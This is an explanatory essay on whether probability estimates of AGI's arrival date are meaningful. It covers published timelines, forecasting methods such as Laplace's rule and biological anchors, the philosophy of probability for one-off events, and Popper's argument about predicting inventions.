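# Do probability estimates of when AGI will arrive tell us anything?

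## What does a probability for AGI's arrival date claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it. People who work in the field, fund it, regulate it or worry about it often say how likely they think AGI is to arrive by some year, such as "10% by 2027" or "50% by 2035". Each number is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence for every date has a probability distribution over when AGI will arrive, which people in the field call a timeline.

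People who use the word "AGI" often have different events in mind. Some mean a system that can do every office job, and others mean one that passes a particular set of tests. Still others forecast transformative AI, defined by its effect on the world, such as a doubling in the rate of technological progress. That effect could come years after the first system capable of it, since firms and laratories take time to put new tools to use. All these events have vague boundaries. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can sensibly plan for even if they can't say which step took them into it. He mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that current systems already qualify, though his own standard is slightly higher.

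### How to read a distribution over dates

Ord's main example is the timeline of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. The event is an AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", and the distribution dates from early 2026. Ord breaks it down by US presidential term:

| Period | Probability of arrival in the period | Cumulative probability at its end |
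|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | |

The cumulative probability is the chance that AGI will have arrived by a given date. Plotted against time, it makes a curve that never falls, and "28% by January 2029" is one point on that curve.

The mode is the single most likely year, where the curve climbs fastest; for Kokotajlo it was 2028. The median, the date at which the curve crosses 50%, was 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. These figures are consistent because the distribution is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive in the past, but it could be delayed by decades. The curve has reached only 27% by the mode in 2028, and it takes until 2030 to gain the other 23 points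 needed for the median. It then rises more slowly, adding 13 points over the whole term that begins in 2033 and leaving more than 10 points for after 2050.

In 2026, a forecaster whose median is 2030 might answer "four years" if pressed for one number. Ord objects that almost everyone would hear this as "between three and five years", which means 2029 to 2031. Kokotajlo gave the whole presidential term from January 2029 to January 2033 only a 35% chance, so those three years can have had at most 35%, and a listener who plans only for them is planning for something Kokotajlo thought would probably not happen. "Four years" also leaves out the one-in-ten chance that AGI arrives within about a year and the one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 25. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood the full curve would sum it up as "no idea", because AGI could arrive next year or six presidential terms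 from now, with a one-in-five chance of falling outside even that range. He admits that this summary understates how much information the curve contains.

Quoting the mode causes a different confusion, because readers can mistake the single most likely year for a precise prediction. In 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027*. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that his median had by then slipped from 2027 to 2028, but that the team kept 2027 because it was still his mode and changing it would have been annoying. Ord says many news outlets reported the scenario as a sharp prediction.

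A timeline also has to allow for the possibility that AGI never comes. If a forecaster takes that possibility seriously, their cumulative curve levels off below 100%. Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, runs a much-quoted question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), whose range of dates stops at the end of 2199. In a copy of the question from about early 2025, users gave a 1.7% probability to AGI not arriving by then, which covers both arrival at a later date, such as 2300, and no arrival at all.

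The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year). It asks separately whether AGI will arrive and, if so, when. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year was 2050. People easily quote the year without the condition, but anyone who held both views would put only a 40% chance (half of 80%) on AGI by 2050, and would reach 50% some years later.

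### Where the estimates stand

By late 2026, published estimates ranged from 2027 to the middle of the century. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a 10 November post by AI Futures authors including Kokotajlo, is at the early end. It forecasts two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the authors expect that in 2027. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is more demanding. It is the milestone in Ord's example and the appropriate one to compare with other people's AGI dates.

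| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One unified system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and meets further criteria | Median October 2032 |
| Ord, early 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
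| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The figures in the first row supersede Kokotajlo's earlier distribution. The version Ord described put at most 27% of the probability before 2028. Within the year, the AI Futures estimates for reaching the same milestone before 2028 were between 35% and 65%.

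Some of the spread comes from the wording. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question describes an adversarial Turing test, in which human judges ask questions designed to expose the machine. A system might pass that test but advise surgeons poorly or be a mediocre tax lawyer. It would then fail the Institute's test, which a system must meet in every mainly non-physical occupation. Forecasts also assume different conditions. Lifland and colleagues set aside the possibility that companies or governments choose to slow down, so someone who agreed with them about the technology but expected a pause would give a later date.

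Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, read the same evidence as AI Futures and, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". The technologist Ramez Naam draws nearly the opposite lesson from the year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter pieces of real work than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. Individual forecasts also cover a wide range of dates. In October 2025, the Metaculus median was June 2033, and the middle half of the distribution stretched from October 2028 to June 2045. Ord takes the lasting disagreement as a reason for everyone to hold a broad distribution.

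### How forecasters produce the numbers

The simplest method is direct judgement. A person weighs what they know about the technology, its funding and its obstacles, and draws a curve that seems right. Ord's median of 2038 appears to come from this method, because he describes the curve's shape without deriving it from a formula.

Surveys, panels and forecasting sites combine many such judgements, and the result depends on the averaging rule. If one forecaster gives 10% and another 50%, the ordinary average is 30%, but the geometric mean of the odds (1 to 9 and 1 to 1) is 1 to 3, or 25%. In a review of forecasts from around 2022, the research organisation Epoch AI used the ordinary average for explicit models and the geometric mean of odds for human judgements, weighting each forecast by how far its staff trusted it. The combined median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgements.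 Epoch AI warned that the models' figure was sensitive to the weights, and even more so to the averaging rule.

A model is a set of equations or rules that turns assumptions into dates. One of those in the review, Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", treats AI research since 1956 as a run of failed attempts. Its starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for the chance of success after a string of failures. If each year counts as one attempt, the rule gives the chance of success within the next *k* years, after *n* failed ones, as

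*k* / (*n* + *k* + 1).

With 64 failed years by 2020, Laplace's rule puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 16/81, or about 20%. But the rule also sets the chance of success in the first year at 50%, which is absurd for AI in 1956, so Davidson used lower values. If the first-year chance is 1%, the final 1 in the formula becomes 99 and the answer drops to 16/179, or about 9%. Both calculations use the same history, so the difference comes entirely from the modeller's judgement about 1956.

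Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model uses far more data. It draws on analogies with brains and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, then projects when somebody could afford that much. Here too Cotra had to choose how to weight the analogies, which give estimates from 10^24 to 10^52 operations.

The AI Futures Project's November forecasts are a recent example of the same mixture. Their largest input was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that progress at the AI company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it, and guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the speed-up came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues turned this into an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times and fed it into several extrapolations, most of which put the Superhuman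 AI Researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. The published forecast is what *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* calls "all-things-considered", meaning that the forecaster starts from the models and adjusts for whatever they leave out. Writing a model down lets other people find the assumption they reject, and it also exposes failures. Lifland and colleagues report that less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

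### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

So every method of reaching a date relies on somebody's judgement, which is where an old distinction in economics begins. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight kept the word "risk" for chances that people can measure. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but knows from experience what fraction will, and can record the loss as a fixed cost. Knight reserved "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others in that way. John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line in 1937. He called the price of copper twenty years ahead uncertain, along with the date at which a new invention would become obsolete, but not the spin of a roulette wheel. He held that nobody has a scientific basis for calculating any probability for such uncertain things.

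Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation gave decision analysts a working version of the idea in 2003. Under deep uncertainty, the people involved in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that links actions to outcomes or the probabilities to put into it. A wide probability distribution alone does not make uncertainty deep. A lottery with a million tickets has a very wide distribution, but it is ordinary risk because everyone accepts the same model and odds.

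AGI's arrival fits the RAND definition well. The five models in Epoch AI's review had medians of 2052, 2064, after 2100 (twice) and after 3000, and they were built on different assumptions about what sort of process leads to AGI. The probabilities in the table above differ about as much. Ord speaks of "deeply uncertain timelines" while offering one distribution of his own, which is consistent, since a person can report a credence about anything. Knight and Keynes would ask why someone who doesn't share that credence should defer to it.

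### Accuracy, information and usefulness

Critics who call AGI timeline estimates worthless may be making any of three separate complaints: that the estimates are inaccurate, that they carry no information, or that nobody can use them.

A forecast carries information if people are more likely to hear it when the event is coming than when it is not, and this can be true even if the forecaster is strongly biased. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is accurate in the sense that her probabilities match the frequencies over a year, but anyone who knows the local climate learns nothing from her about any particular day. A second forecaster says 90% before every wet day and 60% before every dry one. His probabilities are badly off, but a listener who has noticed the pattern knows each day whether it will rain.

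AI forecasts may have a bias of this correctable kind. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most groups had expected too little, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. He says a reader who took the leaders' six months to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That evidence is about near-term progress and may not apply to AGI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, reviewed forecasts of AGI itself from five groups of experts and found none of them especially reliable. This finding concerns accuracy and leaves open how much readers can still learn from the forecasts.

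How precise a forecast must be to be useful depends on the decision. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that the chance of transformative AI within five years is about one in five, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by about a fifth. Suppose the book would do twice as much good as the author's next-best project if it were in time, and that the other project would have its effect immediately. Then writing the book is the better choice unless the chance exceeds 50%, so the author needs only a very rough estimate. A government deciding whether a safety law must be in force by 2027 or can wait until 2029 needs a much more precise one.

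## Can a one-off event have a meaningful probability?

Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 30% predictions by counting how often it rained on the days she gave a 30% chance of rain. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, if at all, so there will be no set of similar events to count. Some critics conclude that "30% by 2030" has no meaning, no matter who says it.

### Frequencies and betting rates

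The objection draws on the frequency interpretation of probability, which John Venn, Hans Reichenbach and Richard von Mises developed in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. On this view, a probability is the long-run proportion of some outcome within a set of events, called the reference class, so "one in six" describes a great many rolls of a die and doesn't apply to a single roll. *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability*, a teaching page from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, gives the example of someone who knows that a coin is loaded but has no idea which way. Laplace would put heads at 1/2, because there is no reason to favour either side. To anyone who thinks of probability as a property of the coin, that is nonsense, since a loaded coin's chance of heads isn't 1/2. They could toss the coin a thousand times to find out what the chance is, but the arrival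 of AGI can't be repeated in this way.

Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti, a few years later, treated probability as a person's degree of belief rather than a property of the event. They measured it by the bets that person would accept, which works even for an event that happens only once. De Finetti defined a probability as the rate *p* at which someone would exchange a sum *S* that depends on an event for a guaranteed sum *pS* (quoted in Hájek 2011). For example, suppose a ticket pays $1 if AGI arrives before 2030. If a forecaster would be willing to buy or sell it for 30 cents, her degree of belief is 30%.

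A forecaster's probabilities still have to be consistent with one another. Suppose she gives a 30% chance that AGI arrives before 2030, 30% that it arrives from 2030 to 2034, and 50% that it arrives before 2035. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 60%. A bookmaker can sell her a $1 ticket on each of the shorter periods for 30 cents apiece, then buy from her a $1 ticket on the whole period for 50 cents. She has paid 60 cents and received 50, and she loses the 10 cents whether or not AGI arrives before 2035, because any $1 she wins on her tickets she owes on the one she sold.

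| AGI arrives | She collects | She owes | Net result, with the 10 cents already lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | $1 | $1 | −10 cents |
| 2030 to 2034 | $1 | $1 | −10 cents |
| 2035 or later, or never | $0 | $0 | −10 cents |

She thought each of the three trades fair, and together they cost her 10 cents whatever happens. Gamblers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a bookmaker can construct one against any betting rates that break the rules of probability but, with some restrictions on the bets, nobody can construct one against rates that obey them. De Finetti called such rates coherent.

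Coherence protects a forecaster from bets that guarantee her a loss, but she could also avoid them by refusing to bet. Inconsistent prices would even guarantee her a profit if a bookmaker mistakenly took the opposite side of each trade. The argument is more convincing as a test of consistency, because a forecaster who prices the same bet at both 60 cents and 50 cents has contradicted herself. Coherence also doesn't require anyone to be right. Someone can coherently be 99% sure that AGI will arrive next Tuesday and 1% sure that it won't, or give it one chance in a billion this century. Ramsey and de Finetti explain what a credence about a one-off event means, but a listener still needs a reason to share it.

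### Three ways to persuade a sceptic

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that no such reason exists for estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence, and they think people have forgotten to do this in the debate about AI. They know of only three ways a forecaster can convince someone who doubts the number.

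Insurers use induction, or reasoning from past cases, when they price a driver's policy from the accidents of similar drivers. How well induction works depends on how closely the past cases resemble the new one. For a coin toss the resemblance is nearly perfect. For car accidents, the choice of data might shift the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The resemblance is weaker for geopolitical events such as Greece leaving the euro, which a forecaster could count as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far weaker still for human extinction caused by AI. People have compared such an extinction to the extinction of animal species, to the industrial revolution and to accidents that killed many people at once. None of these, they argue, shows whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether humans would lose control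 of it.

A forecaster with a reliable theory can use deduction instead, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate the frequency of an impact larger than any on record. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This works because the system is purely physical. The unknowns about AI concern technological progress and how people govern it, and nobody has comparable equations for either.

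That leaves subjective judgement, in which the forecaster gives a number without deriving it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a way to avoid explaining an estimate, since an intuition is only worth something if it draws on past cases or theory. They point to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. After participants had spent months trying to change one another's minds, the median AI expert put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The estimates of the 75th-percentile expert and the 25th-percentile superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100. Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that a good record of predicting elections or wars is evidence of skill at predicting AI-caused extinction.

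Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is narrower than their essay's tone suggests. They say they don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and that better evidence could in theory change their minds. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them.

### From extinction to arrival dates

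Forecasting the arrival of AGI falls somewhere between forecasting a benchmark score and forecasting the end of humanity, so each of the three steps needs re-examining.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to deductive probability estimates applies almost fully to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Their example of weak theory is the assumption that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain, which is one of the analogies Cotra's biological anchors model uses to forecast dates. Her analogies give estimates of the computation needed that differ by many orders of magnitude, and no law of physics determines which one is right.

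Induction is more useful for forecasting when AGI will arrive than for forecasting extinction by AI. No one has observed anything much like an AI-caused extinction, but researchers have decades of records of AI systems improving, with dates, costs and test scores, as well as histories of other inventions that people pursued for a long time. It is hard to decide which of these to count, but each bears on arrival dates more directly than past extinctions of species bear on extinction by AI. However, Narayanan and Kapoor warn of a huge gap between benchmarks and real work, so a forecaster who has extrapolated a test score to 100% must still judge how far a system with that score is from matching skilled humans at nearly everything.

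A guess is less likely to be wildly wrong when common knowledge rules out extreme answers. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal compares guessing the population of Tanzania with guessing the probability of extinction. Someone guessing the population can rule out 20 billion as absurd, and a few hundred because a country that small would be famous for it. The sensible answers cover about five orders of magnitude. The probability of extinction has no such limits. In one survey, AI experts' answers for the next five years ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion. The wording of the question can move answers nearly as far. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. When it gave members of the same sample examples of rare events, such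 as death by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 15 million.

Guesses about AGI's date resemble the guess about Tanzania. Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution put between 76% and 90% of its probability before 2050, while someone who held both median views of the Institute's expert panel would put 40% there. Those estimates differ by a factor of about two, but the gap is wider for earlier dates. AI Futures forecasters gave probabilities of 35% to 65% that AGI would arrive before 2028, while a person who expects AGI around mid-century might say 1% or 0.01% and struggle to explain why one is better. So the worry about unbounded guesses applies much more to "AGI by next year" than to "AGI by 2050".

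Forecasts of dates can also be checked eventually, provided that people agree on what would count as the event. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a Metaculus question on whether machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters had put the chance at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They write that if they believed 96% for AGI in a fuller sense, they would support making its safe management a global priority. They object to the event the question chose, but they treat a probability for its date as meaningful.

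### What a rough number adds

Some people make the stronger claim that a one-off event can't have a probability. Scott Alexander answers them in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with it. He argues that everyone accepts an engineer can sensibly say people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050, but the same phrase also applies to reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, and the three chances are quite different. A space agency might act differently on a 5% chance than on a 25% chance, yet "unlikely" covers both, and Alexander thinks it is silly to make listeners guess which one the speaker meant.

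But numbers don't prevent every misunderstanding. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 15% and considered this optimistic, which bewildered experts. They suspect that forecasters turn vague fears into precise-looking figures, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears. Even so, Khan's listeners could tell from her figure that they disagreed with her about what counts as optimism, which they would probably have missed if she had only called herself an optimist.

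Alexander's example of the forecasting team Samotsvety is more important, because it shows how a probability for a unique event can be connected to the facts, which coherence doesn't require. When the team says that a president has a 17% chance of being impeached, that figure comes from a team whose 17% forecasts come true about 17% of the time. Its estimates also rise and fall with the news by amounts that most people find reasonable, and an oil trader who relied on them would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. Each impeachment is a one-off, but the team makes many forecasts, which anyone can collect and count, and these provide the repetition that frequentists want. If someone still insists that 17% isn't really a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

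The example can't establish that good political forecasters are also good at predicting when AGI will arrive. Alexander concedes that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars or impeachment, but he thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

He also claims that total uncertainty about a statement means assigning it a probability of 50%. In his example, a person who has no idea what the words mean should give a 50% chance that bloxors are greeblic. This rule gives conflicting answers for quantities, though it seems harmless for a single yes-or-no question about nonsense words. Hájek describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If we know nothing about how the sizes vary, the chance that a cube's side is under half a foot seems to be 1/2. But the same cubes have faces of up to one square foot, and a side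 under half a foot means a face under a quarter of a square foot, so the chance now seems to be 1/4. If we use volume instead, it seems to be 1/8.

Dates of arrival have the same problem. Suppose a person knows only that AGI is between one and 100 years away. If every year is equally likely, the chance that it comes within ten years is about 9%. If the person is instead equally unsure about the order of magnitude, so that a wait of one to ten years is as likely as a wait of ten to 100, the chance is 50%. Knowing only the range gives no reason to prefer either assumption, so anyone who offers either figure is relying on some further belief about how inventions happen. Alexander accepts a version of this. He says people balk at giving a 50% chance to AI destroying the world because they know a good deal, including that most technologies haven't destroyed it.

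The reverse mistake is to treat uncertainty as reassuring. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander describes an argument that he says people made for years about AI timelines, that nobody has any idea what will happen and therefore it will be fine. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of radical technologies, that extinction is one distant possibility among many, and that society should go ahead anyway. Alexander asks readers to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien ship approaching Earth. The outcome would be extremely uncertain, but few people would relax. Similarly, the claim that nobody can predict when AGI will come supports neither "AGI is a long way off" nor "AGI is close".

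Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit the fallacy in this bare form, since they want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replied by asking by how much. She objects that people who reject probabilities still make claims about likelihood, in words that are harder to check. She compares the news coverage before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine with the forecasts on Metaculus. In mid-December 2021 one magazine wrote that Moscow probably wouldn't move, and in late January President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". Two weeks before the war, an outlet ran a headline stating flatly that it would not happen. The Metaculus forecast was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and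 Russia invaded on 24 February. Readers could see the Metaculus forecast rise without having to decide whether "distinct possibility" meant a higher probability than "probably won't".

Hickman also argues that stating probabilities as numbers shows where people disagree, and her own example unintentionally shows that it can also expose inconsistencies in one person's estimates. She imagines someone who puts the chance of AI extinction at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, which they give a 1% chance. These figures are incoherent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the person's original total. A bookmaker could exploit the inconsistency. Nobody could have spotted it if the person had said that extinction was "very unlikely" and that a big cyberattack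 would be "worrying".

### Who is owed an explanation

Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about legitimacy, which would apply even if someone's estimates were accurate. They hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that this matters most when the burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. They have in mind a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify, which would hurt the companies and researchers who use such models. The government would have to explain to them how the probability behind the ban was reached, so the forecaster would first have to explain it to the government. A lucky guess would fail this standard even if it came true, because the forecaster could not justify it. The standard does not apply to companies and other private decision-makers.

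The standard is reasonable, but avoiding numbers doesn't obviously help a government meet it. Suppose a safety law would cost $1 billion. It would prevent $10 billion of harm if AGI arrived within five years, and none otherwise. On cost alone, the law is worth passing if the chance of AGI arriving in that time is above 10%. A legislature that weighs those costs and rejects the law has treated the chance as below 10%, whether or not anyone mentioned a figure, and the people who would suffer the harm could fairly ask why.

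Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the burden of proof falls on those who call for restrictions, who must justify their probabilities, and not on those who want to leave people alone. A state could adopt and defend that rule without estimating anything, much as courts presume innocence. But the rule is controversial, and the people it leaves exposed are as entitled to reject it as software companies are to reject a forecast. Both groups can demand to see the reasoning. An explicit probability helps with that if its assumptions are stated too, because an opponent can then say which one is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that forecasts should come with a clear account of the method and evidence, and that policymakers should ignore surveys that only report an average. By that standard, a government has more reason to rely on a timeline from a published model than on a bare median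 from a poll, even if the two agree. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask for less justification when less is at stake, as with preparing for economic disruption.

### Two estimates of 30%

A probability alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Alexander gives the examples of a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unidentified process whose outcomes a stranger has randomly labelled "heads" and "tails". The right probability for heads is 50% in all three. He sees nothing wrong with this, because the number describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much the speaker knows can ask.

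Keynes had already named the missing quantity in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), calling it the weight of the evidence. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight, because the conclusion then rests on more evidence. He compared an urn known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls with one that holds them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both, but the weight is greater for the first.

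The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser divide confidence in an estimate into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ, and how much the estimate is likely to change with new information. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that AI extinction forecasts do badly on the first two. The evidence for AGI timelines is somewhat better, for the reasons given above, but reasonable opinions still vary widely. The timelines also change a great deal, as the AI Futures forecasts did during 2026.

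That third part can change what a person should do. Imagine two advisers who each give AGI a 30% chance of arriving within five years. The first has weighed all the available evidence and expects to learn little more for some time. The second thinks two models are equally likely to be right, one giving 55% and the other 5%, and expects to learn which is right from next year's results. A precaution costs $10 million and will save $40 million if AGI arrives within the five years. By either adviser's estimate, taking it now has an expected gain of $2 million (30% of 40, minus 10). A client who trusts the first adviser should take it now, but one who trusts the second should wait, provided the precaution will work just as well in a year. There is a half chance that the 55% model will prove right, making the precaution worth $12 million; otherwise the client will skip it and lose nothing. The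 expected gain from waiting is therefore $6 million, three times the gain from acting now.

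## Can an invention be dated before anyone knows how to make it?

Both of those advisers had some model of when AGI would arrive. A more radical objection is that nobody could have such a model, because foreseeing an invention requires the knowledge that its inventor will supply. The philosopher Karl Popper made the general argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), and Alasdair MacIntyre restated it memorably in *After Virtue* (1981).

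### Predicting the wheel

Popper was attacking Marxism and other theories that claim scientific laws let people predict the course of history. According to Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, he argued that the growth of knowledge influences history and that nobody can rationally predict that growth, so nobody can predict history. He considered the second premise a matter of logic, because if we could predict today what people will discover later, we would already know it, and it would no longer be a later discovery.

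MacIntyre, who credits the example to Popper, imagines two people talking in the Old Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done so. In numbered steps, the argument runs:

1. To predict an invention, a person must say what it is.
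2. To say in full what it is, is to invent it.
3. So anyone who predicts an invention in full has already invented it.
4. Nobody can later invent what someone has already invented.
5. So nobody can predict a future invention in full.

Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of claims that AGI is near, applies this to AI. On this view, predicting AGI requires knowing how to build it, and Bouchard doubts that anyone knows that yet. If this is right, AGI is unpredictable in principle, and better data or cleverer forecasters wouldn't help. Bouchard offers this as an interesting argument rather than a proof.

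### Knowing what and knowing when

Bouchard's conclusion omits the words "in full", which appear in Popper's. Nobody can write down a design for AGI before having one, but a timeline only describes what AGI will be able to do and attaches probabilities to dates. Someone in the Stone Age could have predicted a device that lets one person move a load that then took ten, without inventing the wheel. The second premise is false for descriptions of what an invention will do.

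The Mises Wire essay criticises Popper on similar grounds, because he defines future knowledge as knowledge that nobody has yet, so no successful prediction can count as an example of it. The essay compares him to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong, since nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is a tautology, and it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the class can't answer. The essay also mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to make a set.

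Popper's argument is much stronger when people lack even a rough description of the invention or discovery. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays by accident in 1895. In 1890 nobody could have given a probability that someone would discover them by 1900, because nobody had the concept. Nobody could have extrapolated from a trend either, since no one was measuring progress towards them.

By contrast, Moore's law let people forecast progress in computer chips without knowing in detail how engineers would achieve it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and he projected the trend ten years ahead. In 1975 he changed the expected doubling time to about two years. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so a forecaster would have expected it in ten years at the first rate and 20 at the second.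 That is a large difference, but a forecaster using either rate would have known far more than someone with no idea of the date.

AGI has something in common with both cases. People can describe what it would do, and humans show that general intelligence is possible. But a chip with a million transistors is the same kind of thing as a chip with a thousand, and engineers can count the transistors on each, whereas there is no agreed way to measure how much of AGI is finished. Trends in computing power and test scores help to date AGI if it will come from scaling up methods that already work, but they help much less if it depends on an idea as unforeseen today as X-rays were in 1890. A forecaster who takes Popper seriously should therefore assign some probability to AGI needing such an idea, and spread that probability over a wide range of dates.

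The argument also can't show that AGI is far away. If nobody can predict when the missing knowledge will turn up, we can't rule out next year. So Bouchard needs some other support for considering near-term AGI less likely than Jill Stein, a minor-party politician, winning the next US presidential election.

### Counting failed years

Suppose a forecaster ignores all trends and uses only the fact that people have tried to build AGI for *n* years and failed. Laplace's rule still gives a probability. Its formula follows from treating each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and assuming at the start that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

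For any particular *p*, the chance of *N* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The average of this over all values of *p* is

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*N* d*p* = 1/(*N* + 1).

So, before anyone starts, the chance of *n* failed years is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of *n* + *m* failed years is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *m* years will fail too, once *n* have failed. It is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which leaves a chance of success within *m* more years of

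1 − (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

People usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. From then to the end of 2025 there were 70 failed years, so the chance of AGI in the next ten is 10/81, or about 12%. But someone could argue that serious attempts began only in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and many researchers turned to deep learning. That leaves 14 failed years and a chance of 10/25, or 40%. The later start also moves the median date from 2096 to 2040, because under the rule the chance reaches 50% when *m* is *n* + 1.

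These two forecasters agree about everything that happened but disagree about which years were attempts at the same thing, and Laplace's rule can't settle that. This is an instance of the reference-class problem. Any event belongs to many sets of past cases with different base rates, and the event itself doesn't show which set to use. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about induction was a version of this problem. Waiting doesn't resolve the disagreement quickly either, since each further year without AGI adds one failure to both counts.

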